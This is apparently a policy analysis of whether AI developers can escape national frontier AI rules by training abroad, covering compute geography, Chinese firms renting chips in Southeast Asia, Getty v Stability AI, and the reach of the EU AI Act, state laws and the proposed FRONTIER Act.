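A government that sees developers moving away can rewrite its rule. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe the interaction between governments and companies as a three-step game. First, a government decides whether to regulate, normally starting with conduct on its own territory, where it has police and agencies and can find out what is happening. Companies then comply, withdraw or evade. Evasion means moving the activity to a country with looser rules while still hoping to supply customers in the original one. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to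 conduct abroad.

In the terms used above, a developer evades the law when R is less than C, and extending the law turns a rule about where models are trained into a rule about sales. Lancieri and colleagues expect evasion to be difficult for makers of bulky goods such as cars, which officials can seize at the border, and much easier for providers of digital services.

Of these cases, Google Books is the closest to AI training. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it successfully defended the copying in court as fair use, and then made the service available in Europe. European copyright law did not cover the scanning, which took place elsewhere, and displaying short snippets did not trigger liability, so Google could serve European readers without following the European rule on copying.

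In other cases, governments have extended their laws to cover data and conduct abroad. An American appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI any emails stored in European data centres. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which obliges companies based in the United States to hand over data under a warrant or subpoena wherever it is stored. American and EU competition authorities had already begun applying their laws to any price-fixing agreement that raised prices at home, even if the companies had made it abroad.

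The game between a government and a company can end in no regulation, compliance, a mix of compliance and evasion that the government tolerates, or withdrawal. Google and Meta left China because they did not want to meet some of its requirements. Moving and withdrawing are both costly, and Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion relatively rare, partly because companies know that governments can make evasion more expensive.

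Let q be the probability, as the developer sees it, that the government will extend its rule to sales after the developer has moved. Complying at once costs C. Moving costs R, plus a chance q of having to pay C as well. If the market is worth more than C, the developer moves only if R is less than (1 − q)C. With R = 5 and C = 8, a 37.5 percent chance of an extension cancels the gain from moving. The threat has little effect in a market worth 3, because the developer would leave rather than comply with an extended rule. It would then lose at most 8 in total, including the 5 it spent on moving, which is no more than the cost of complying at once.

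Governments do not write every rule to cover conduct abroad because enforcement there is expensive and because, if many countries wrote such rules, companies would face overlapping and sometimes contradictory duties. Other governments can also compete for the companies that leave. Lancieri and colleagues point to Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation and gained well-paid jobs and exports, while other EU countries bore some of the costs. A host government that offers such terms lowers R, and a large enough subsidy could make moving profitable even without a mandate to escape.

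When several governments regulate at once, Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results: separate national rules that coexist, international harmonisation, one jurisdiction's rule spreading through companies, or fragmentation into incompatible regimes. As an example of a rule spreading, they cite Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C charging ports on iPhones after the EU required them. For AI they predict fragmentation with occasional cooperation, because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and will not let another country set the terms. In a shorter account of the work, they suggest that the Trump administration may have invited companies to move to the United States with its January 2025 order removing AI safety requirements.

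The prediction depends on a judgement about what governments want. The game sets out the moves each side can make and the possible outcomes, but it has no figures for C, P or R, so it cannot show which outcome a particular mandate would produce.

### What the arithmetic omits

More formal models also have gaps. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) uses game theory to study users, AI creators and regulators, but acknowledges that it leaves out company relocation and competition between regulatory blocs, among other things. It suggests modelling each bloc as an island loosely linked to the others, so that creators can migrate to friendlier regimes and regulators can copy more successful ones. Even without such a model, we can see that several of the quantities above depend on what others do.

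The most important factor omitted so far is competition from rivals. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from an American think tank opposed to such rules, argues that Western AI firms divert talent and capital into compliance while Chinese competitors face no comparable burden at home. It also warns that delays in reaching the market hurt AI firms. The paper mainly targets the EU's Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on selected large platforms. A training mandate tied to sales would also bind Chinese developers that sell in the country, so the objection applies mainly to competition in third countries.

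Compliance can also become more attractive when rivals leave. Suppose four developers share a market worth 12, so each expects 3, and compliance costs 8. Each would leave if it assumed that the others would stay. But if three leave, the last could have the whole market and make a profit of 4. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that the EU's AI Act could, by making entry harder, make profits more secure for the companies that enter. One developer that meets a hard standard, as Honda did with its engine, could therefore restore leverage that the government seemed to have lost.

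P measures the developer's interest in the market but not what its customers gain. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, observes that competition may leave most of the economic value with end users. If so, a country could lose far more from a withdrawal than the developer would. That weakens the government's bargaining position, since the government may give way first.

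Reputation can offset part of C. Customers outside the regulated country may take compliance as a sign of quality and resent a company that gives them a less carefully developed product. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) cites Anthropic as a company that has made safety and transparency part of its market position, "at least, as narratives". The size of this effect is hard to judge, and the same paper describes developers as currently putting capabilities ahead of safety research.

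Investors affect P itself. Many AI companies lose money for years, so P is mostly a forecast, and a developer might comply at a loss to keep its place in a growing market. But investors might prefer to invest where returns come sooner. Competition would limit that shift, because capital flowing into unregulated markets would drive down returns there.

Other governments can change the outcome after a developer has chosen. *From Turing to Tomorrow* raises the possibility that the Trump administration will treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach. If the United States retaliated, the regulating country would suffer losses that the inequalities leave out, and it might drop a mandate that developers were willing to obey.

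A developer's home government can also cut it off from a foreign market. The United States did this in 2026 by enforcing export controls on access to a running AI model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that legal commentators called this unprecedented, and adds that China could restrict its own companies' future models. While such an order lasts, P is zero for the countries it covers, so the developer gains nothing by complying with their mandates.

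## Moving training to another country

In the arithmetic above, if a rule applies based on where training takes place, a developer moves when R, the cost of moving, is less than C, the cost of complying. R is low if a suitable data centre abroad has room to rent, and much higher if somebody has to build one first.

### Where the computing power is

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of where companies build data centres, puts the American share at about 75 percent in 2025 and the EU's at less than 5 percent. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates from customs and production records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves about 18 percent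 for every other country, and much of it already has customers.

The largest sites are American too. The site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, was the biggest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than New Carlisle alone.

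None of these three sites is in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. A California rule that covered only training within the state would therefore apply to none of them, even if no developer moved to avoid it. A federal rule that covered only training within the United States would apply to all three, and a developer trying to escape it could not find an equivalent site to rent in Europe.

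### What a new site takes

The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Reaching a full gigawatt can take longer. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives Epoch's range for large sites as just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. Colossus 2 was expected to be the fastest, and Quartz (2026) reported that it was aiming for a gigawatt in 12 months. These projects are mostly American. Epoch AI counts from when it can see land being cleared or finds a permit for the work, so its figures exclude the time spent finding a site and a power supply.

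To compare countries, Phillips-Robins and colleagues measured how long projects took from approval until their first chips were running. The average was about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States, and most of the ten countries they studied took two to three years. They warn that each estimate is very uncertain, and the Emirati figure does not include possible delays from the war in Iran.

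A developer that moved training abroad could also fall behind while it built a new site. According to Epoch, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, a developer that spent two years building a copy of today's largest site would open it with about a tenth of the capacity of the largest site at that time.

Chips are the tightest constraint. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding limit on how fast anyone can add compute, because new factories take years to build. A developer that wanted to leave therefore could not quickly buy a second set. It could ship the chips it already has, but they would be unusable in transit, and exporting them to some countries would require a US licence. The US government could also use its authority over the company to stop it from leaving.

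Money is less of an obstacle for the leading companies. According to an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic, financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the company's growth. New data centers are still expensive. Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the capital cost at about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including about $30 billion for computing hardware. Most of the remaining $14 billion pays for buildings, cooling and electrical equipment that a developer would have to leave behind if it moved.

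Many countries have enough electricity that they could take in one developer's training site, but few could take in the whole American industry. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an industry drawing 30 gigawatts would need the equivalent of about 25 percent of Japan's power supply, 50 percent of France's or 90 percent of Britain's. A single site drawing one gigawatt would need only about 3 percent of Britain's.

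Staff are the smallest obstacle to moving a training run, because engineers can operate rented chips from their existing offices.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt American site, which they value at about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much various setbacks would reduce that value.

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
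| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Opening six months late | $353 million |
| Usual state tax incentives removed | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

The model rests mainly on public data and is presented as more reliable for trends than for any single figure. Scaling it crudely to a gigawatt gives a cost of about $5.4 billion for a year's delay, excluding what a developer would lose if rivals released better models in the meantime. R is therefore likely to be billions of dollars for a developer that has to wait for a new site.

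Developers can also gain from moving if another country lets them start sooner. A foreign government that could supply power six months earlier would offer a builder about as much value as a typical package of American state tax breaks. Similarly, if a home government made developers wait a year for permission to train, the delay would cost them more than they could gain from most foreign subsidies.

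### Chinese firms that train abroad

Chinese AI companies already train outside their own country. American export controls bar Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips, including the B200, to buyers in China. But because the controls were written to restrict where the hardware went, they did not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in a third country. The US government addressed that gap with a remote access rule in November 2026.

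In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to train an AI model on rented servers and take it home, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). By November, the Financial Times was reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. The finished models can then run in China on older or Chinese-made chips.

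ByteDance's plans in Malaysia are the best documented. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, again drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes a plan for about 36,000 B200 chips, with hardware costing more than $2.5 billion. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company set up in late 2023, would own and operate the chips and lease them to ByteDance, as it had done with older Nvidia chips since February 2025. The plan was partly an ordinary foreign expansion, because ByteDance wanted the capacity for research outside China and for its customers abroad, who bring in about a quarter of its revenue.

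It was also legal, because ByteDance was not on the American government's list of restricted companies and exports of these chips to Malaysia did not usually need a licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The same report mentions a possible second cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. In Norway, ByteDance rented more than 2,000 B200s from the British firm Nscale through a Singapore subsidiary called Spring, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). Spring supplied 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale's filings for its American share offering did not mention ByteDance.

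In July 2026 the White House accused another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of training its Kimi K3 model in Thailand on servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to a Thai report, MGR Online's *รู้จัก Moonshot AI*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the American accusations groundless. Moonshot has also been in talks to rent at least 8,000 chips in a European data centre, mainly to run models, and has asked about training capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

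This kind of demand, along with demand from American cloud companies, has helped Malaysia's data centre industry grow very quickly. Capacity in the state of Johor, across the strait from Singapore, has risen from under 400 megawatts to more than 2.3 gigawatts. Aolani alone has signed preliminary letters of intent for another 500 megawatts in Malaysia, which would bring its planned total to as much as 580 megawatts by 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026).

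These cases are good evidence that a company can train in one country while its management stays in another, and that intermediaries will appear to supply the chips. Aolani was leasing Nvidia servers to ByteDance little more than a year after it was incorporated. The cases also show how a company can get around a rule that applies only in a particular place without breaking it.

The Chinese firms' moves are much weaker evidence that American developers would leave to escape a safety duty. The Chinese firms went abroad to get better chips than they could buy at home, whereas an American developer would be leaving the country with the largest supply. ByteDance's deployment is also much smaller than a large American site. OpenAI's Abilene site was running an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips on just over 200 megawatts in December 2025. At that ratio, ByteDance's 36,000 chips would need roughly 75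 megawatts, about a fourteenth of the capacity at New Carlisle.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

A British copyright case shows more clearly what a rule based on where training happens can miss. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the London company Stability AI, which had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of images from the internet, including Getty's.

Stability did not deny copying the pictures but argued that none of the copying had happened in the United Kingdom. British copyright law covers only copying that takes place there. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Getty pressed the claim because some of Stability's staff and contractors worked in the United Kingdom and might have copied images there. But the training process was complicated and Stability had kept limited records, so Getty struggled to establish where the copying had happened.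 At the trial in 2025, Stability's witnesses testified that all the training had taken place on cloud servers outside the country, and Getty dropped the claim.

Getty still had a claim that did not depend on where the training took place. British law can treat an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. This rule is closer to the American ban on importing uncertified cars. The High Court rejected the claim on 4 November 2025 because it did not accept that the model was itself a copy of Getty's pictures. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

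Stability fell outside the rule without relocating. It had its headquarters in London and rented servers abroad, as many AI companies do, and its reasons for doing so did not affect the case. A British training mandate limited to British territory would not have covered Stable Diffusion either, because the model was trained abroad. A mandate could at least avoid Getty's difficulty with proof by requiring developers to record where each stage of training takes place. If Getty wins its appeal, British courts will be able to hold a model unlawful because of how its developer made it abroad, so moving the training would give much less protection.

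### Threats to leave, and what followed

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. A few days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. OpenAI stayed and signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting them. Meta refused to sign the code but also stayed, although it had held some models back from Europe.

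Altman was threatening to give up European customers, not to move training, and OpenAI's main training sites were already in the United States.

Warnings about California's SB 1047 concerned people and companies leaving the state. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that this made no sense, because the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters. He added that the industry had wrongly predicted the same thing about the state's privacy law. The governor vetoed the bill that September, so OpenAI's prediction was never tested.

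A year later the governor signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta kept their headquarters in California. Some companies and investors that disliked state laws lobbied Congress to override them, which is much cheaper than moving.

The record suggests that lawmakers should partly discount warnings of this kind. The laws that passed cost developers little compared with what they earn in Europe or spend on training, so even a company that meant its threat had no reason to carry it out. But no developer has yet faced a law that could stop it from training its next model. Such a law would make C much larger and leave R unchanged.

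### What environmental rules did to factories

Economists have studied a similar question for decades. The pollution haven hypothesis holds that factories move to countries with weak environmental rules. Most of the evidence supports a weaker claim, that stricter rules push some production abroad but do not drive all industry out of the regulated country.

Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. The Clean Air Act's later amendments led the regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. The most heavily regulated firms did not favour developing countries, where one might expect the weakest rules. Levinson and Taylor's *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries between 1977 and 1986. For the average industry,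 rising regulatory costs accounted for about 10 percent of the growth in trade.

Some individual industries moved much more. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) found that exports of used car batteries to Mexico rose markedly after the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009. Mexican recycling plants increased production, and the health of babies born within two miles of them got worse. Air quality in the United States improved partly because the pollution moved to Mexico.

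Production can also shift within a country. Michael Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002) compared American counties that had to regulate polluters strictly with counties that did not. Over 15 years, polluting industries in the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to the others. Some of those jobs moved to laxer counties, so the national loss was smaller. California would likewise risk losing training to other states if it put a strict duty on its data centres.

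Compliance is a small expense for most factories, which helps explain the modest averages. In a 1995 review, Adam Jaffe and colleagues put the cost of federal environmental rules at about 2 percent of manufacturers' total costs. A training mandate that required only documents and tests might cost a frontier developer a similarly small share. A mandate that delayed a new model for a year would cost far more, and the factory studies offer little evidence about rules that expensive.

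In *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), Ederington, Levinson and Minier found that environmental costs had a larger effect on trade in industries that could move easily. Heavy polluters tend to be hard to move, which is another reason why the average effects are small. Developers can run AI training from a distance, which makes it more mobile than a steelworks, but it needs a gigawatt of power and scarce chips.

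Frontier training becomes easier to move over a few years. Factory owners rarely dismantle a working plant because of a new rule and more often build the next one elsewhere. AI developers could do the same, since choosing another country for a new site costs much less than abandoning an existing one. In most industries, old plants stay important for decades, so a change in where companies build takes a long time to matter. But if the size of the largest AI site keeps doubling every seven months, today's largest data centre will be far from the frontier in two years. Developers could then move most frontier training abroad by building the next generation of sites there, while keeping every American site open. Relocation might therefore undermine a mandate by its third year, even if that seems unlikely in the first.

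### How much of a lead leakage could erase

Even if no developer relocates, a national mandate can also fail through leakage, as rivals outside the rule gain ground on the developers it slows. For an American mandate, the main rivals are Chinese. No mandate has yet slowed frontier training long enough for anyone to measure the effect, but the current gap between American and Chinese developers gives an idea of how much American developers could slow down before losing their lead.

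According to an estimate from early 2026, based on an index that combines many benchmarks, Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months. Tom's Hardware described Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as "a matter of months" behind.

Suppose American developers lead by g months and a mandate slows them to a fraction r of their normal pace, while everyone else continues at full speed. After t months the mandate has cost the American companies (1 − r)t months of progress, so the others catch up when

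t = g / (1 − r)

Developers with a seven-month lead would lose it in 14 months if they worked at half speed, but would keep it for almost six years if they worked 10 percent slower. If a mandate stopped training until somebody worked out how to show that a model was safe, the lead would last seven months.

Once the others have caught up, the frontier advances at its old speed but seven months later than it otherwise would have. In this simple model, a mandate on one country's developers can delay the world's most capable models by at most that country's lead. Seven months might be useful if safety researchers were close to an answer, but it would help little if they needed five years. The case for a mild mandate is stronger, because it could go on for years before using up the lead.

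The calculation assumes that the followers do not depend on the leaders, which is doubtful. The White House also accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to build Kimi K3. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. According to MGR Online, Anthropic had detected more than 3.4 million exchanges from fake accounts linked to senior Moonshot staff. Some analysts doubted that distillation alone could explain K3, because Fable had been public for only a short time. But if Chinese developers learn even partly from American models, slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too, and the American lead would last longer than the calculation suggests.

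Chinese companies also have much less computing power and revenue than their American rivals. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Catching up with a published frontier takes fewer resources than advancing it, so these firms might slow down once they had nobody to follow. But they would gain revenue from customers tired of waiting for delayed American models, and they could get more computing power by renting chips abroad.

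## Duties triggered by selling, serving or using a model

Moving a training run abroad lets a developer avoid a rule only if the rule depends on where the training happens. The main frontier AI laws in Europe and the United States impose duties based on an event, such as offering a model to customers, or a status, such as having trained a model above a certain size. They do not depend on training location alone. Whether a developer can escape one of these laws depends on how the law defines a few terms.

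### The EU: placing a model on the market

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act distinguishes between AI systems, which are the applications people use, and the general-purpose models inside them. Frontier developers are mainly affected by the duties on models. Under Article 2, these apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established and wherever the model was trained.

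Article 3 defines placing on the market as first making a model available in the EU. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free of charge, so a free chatbot counts. So does access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's own servers. Recital 97 lists APIs alongside downloads and physical copies. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which create no duties. A developer that builds its model into its own product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has also placed the model on the market. Neither an API nor such a product requires the weights to enter Europe.

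The heavier duties apply to models that pose systemic risk. Article 51 presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below that threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their compute well ahead, so the notice can be due before training ends.

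Three articles set out what providers owe:

- Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.
- Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative there before it places the model on the market.
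- Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware against attack.

Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, but Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The two provisions are consistent if selling a model brings its developer under the Act and makes it responsible for risks that arose earlier. On this reading, a developer with no plans to sell in Europe has no duties under the Act, but one that plans to sell there has good reason to assess risks during training, since it cannot go back and test a checkpoint it did not keep.

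Under recital 106, the copyright policy that the EU requires of providers must apply wherever the copying for training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by following lower standards elsewhere. Getty dropped its training claim against Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the copying had happened in the United Kingdom, and the recital is meant to stop the place of copying from mattering. But a recital cannot by itself extend copyright law to another country. Providers owe the duty to the regulator, and only the Commission can enforce it, so a photo agency would gain no new right to sue.

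The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026, although models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to order a withdrawal resembles EPA's power to revoke a car's certificate, but EPA approved each design before anyone could sell it, whereas a developer needs no approval to launch a model in Europe.

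### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold, so the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would owe the full set of duties in Europe and none in California.

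Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model before or when deploying it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. "Deploy" means making a model available to a third party. Sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count, so a company can give outside testers early access without triggering the report.

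SB 53 does not specify where a model must be trained or where its developer must be based. Read literally, it covers a developer with no connection to California. California courts presume that state statutes do not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant them to, so that reading would probably fail. The question has had little practical importance because most leading developers are based in California.

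New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, explicitly limits its scope to frontier models developed, deployed or operated, wholly or partly, in the state. A model trained in Texas is covered once New Yorkers can use it, but not if it is only used in-house in Texas. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul obtained amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

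Illinois' SB 315 follows the same pattern but is the only one of the three to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Drafts in California and New York contained similar requirements, but legislators removed them before the bills became law, according to CSIS. None of the leading developers is based in Illinois, so its law depends on reaching companies from other states.

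| Law | What triggers the duties | Reach over training elsewhere | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Covers any provider that offers the model in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall |
| California SB 53 | Training or starting to train a model above 10^26 operations, with some duties at deployment and others above $500 million in revenue | No territorial clause, so clear for Californian companies and doubtful for those with no link to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
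| New York RAISE Act | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model wholly or partly in the state | Covers a model trained elsewhere once it is available in New York | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Being a large developer of frontier models | Aimed at companies based in other states | Civil penalties |

The American penalties are small. A company just above California's revenue threshold can be fined at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for one violation, whereas carmakers faced a separate fine for every car.

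### A developer based in Japan that trains in Malaysia

Suppose a company headquartered in Japan earns $2 billion a year and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in a data centre it rents in Malaysia.

If the company's users are in Germany, the EU AI Act applies in full, even though the model was trained in Malaysia. The company must notify the Commission, appoint a representative in the EU and carry out the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and it risks a fine of up to $60 million. It also meets every part of California's definition of a frontier developer, but it faces little risk of enforcement there because it has no customers, staff or servers in the state. New York's law does not apply because none of the company's activity takes place in New York.

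If the company's users are in the United States instead, New York's law applies because the model is available there, and California now has a connection to the company through its customers. The EU's duties on models no longer apply. Article 2 does cover foreign providers of AI systems when people use the output in the EU, which might happen if an American law firm sent a German client a memo that the company's chatbot had drafted. But that clause covers applications and imposes different duties.

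If the company stops selling access to the model and uses it only in Japan, to trade on financial markets, it no longer places the model on the EU market or deploys it in New York. The wording of California's law still covers the company, but the company still has no connection to the state. None of the three laws' duties then apply, even though the model is just as capable.

If the company moved its headquarters to San Francisco, it would be a large frontier developer under SB 53, given its $2 billion in revenue. It would then owe California a safety framework and quarterly summaries of its internal-use risks, even though it trained the model in Malaysia and had no customers for it.

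### Models that stay inside the company

The Japanese trading firm is an example of the internal-use gap. A sales rule does not apply to a model until its developer offers it to someone else, but theft, misuse and loss of control are possible before then. According to CSIS, in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. Anthropic had the model in-house before offering it to anyone.

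In Europe, the size of the gap depends on recital 97. It exempts a developer's own model from the duties if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat internal use that is essential to a product, or that affects the rights of people in the EU, as placing the model on the market. If the Japanese company used its model to run an insurance business in Germany, the Commission would have a good argument that the Act applied.

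The harder case is a model that a developer uses to build other models. Suppose a company keeps its best model in-house to write code and generate training data for a smaller model that it sells in Europe. One could argue that the larger model is essential to providing the smaller one, or that it is a research tool, which Article 2 excludes. Recital 97 does not settle the question, and a developer with a powerful unreleased model would benefit from the second reading.

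The American state laws handle internal use better because their duties apply to the company. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. But a start-up could spend billions of investors' dollars on a frontier model, sell nothing and stay below the law's $500 million revenue threshold. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not owe the state a framework or internal-use summaries. A test based on research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would cover such a company.

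A revenue test makes sense as a way to spare small firms, but it works badly for internal use, because the developer most likely to escape a sales rule also has the least revenue.

### The FRONTIER Act and other federal bills

Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute, but several bills would apply to a model before anyone sells it. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026.

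The bill covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. In American law, foreign commerce means commerce between the United States and other countries. The Japanese company would therefore be covered if it sold to Americans, wherever it trained the model, but not if it had no dealings with the United States.

Obligations rise with a developer's size, measured over the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, it would have to file a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department, mostly recording who owns and runs the company. This is closer to registering a business than to licensing a training run, since the department would not judge the model before accepting the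 form, and the penalty for failing to file is only $10,000 a day. Large developers would also report every three months on the risks of using their models internally.

A developer counts as very large if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. It would have to hire a government-licensed private body, called an independent verification organisation, to assess its safety work at least every six months. The assessor would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Unlike the state laws, this sets a standard for whether safety work is adequate, and the standard expressly covers internal use. Both size tests require revenue as well as spending, so a start-up that sold nothing would be exempt from the reports and the assessment.

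Emergency orders would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure has these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time.
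2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it, and normally lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer can ask within 10 days for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, or $900 million over the 90 days of a final order, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would also bind the developer's affiliates, its successors and anyone who knowingly helped it, so a company could not lawfully continue the work through a foreign subsidiary. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would extend to later models trained substantially on the restricted model's outputs. That would stop a developer from copying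 a banned model's abilities into a new one, but a foreign rival that distilled the model independently would not be bound.

The word "imminent" adds less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. A Secretary could therefore argue that a model presents an imminent risk today even if any disaster is years away. Developers would argue for a narrower reading, and courts would have to decide.

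The power is also narrower than a training mandate in a more basic way. Under the affirmative-safety proposals, the developer must show that a model is safe before going ahead. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer can go ahead until the Secretary shows that the model is dangerous, which requires good information about work inside a private company. The bill supplies some of that information. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, members of the public can file reports, and a licensed assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But a small company with no assessor might never come to the Secretary's attention.

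The bill also lets officials raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it.

The other proposals would apply at different stages. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes three of them, and *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) covers the Senate talks.

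| Proposal | Stage it would reach | Main duty or power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Development, release and internal use | Reports, outside assessment and emergency orders |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development, and release of superintelligence | A pause on advanced development until a federal agency exists |
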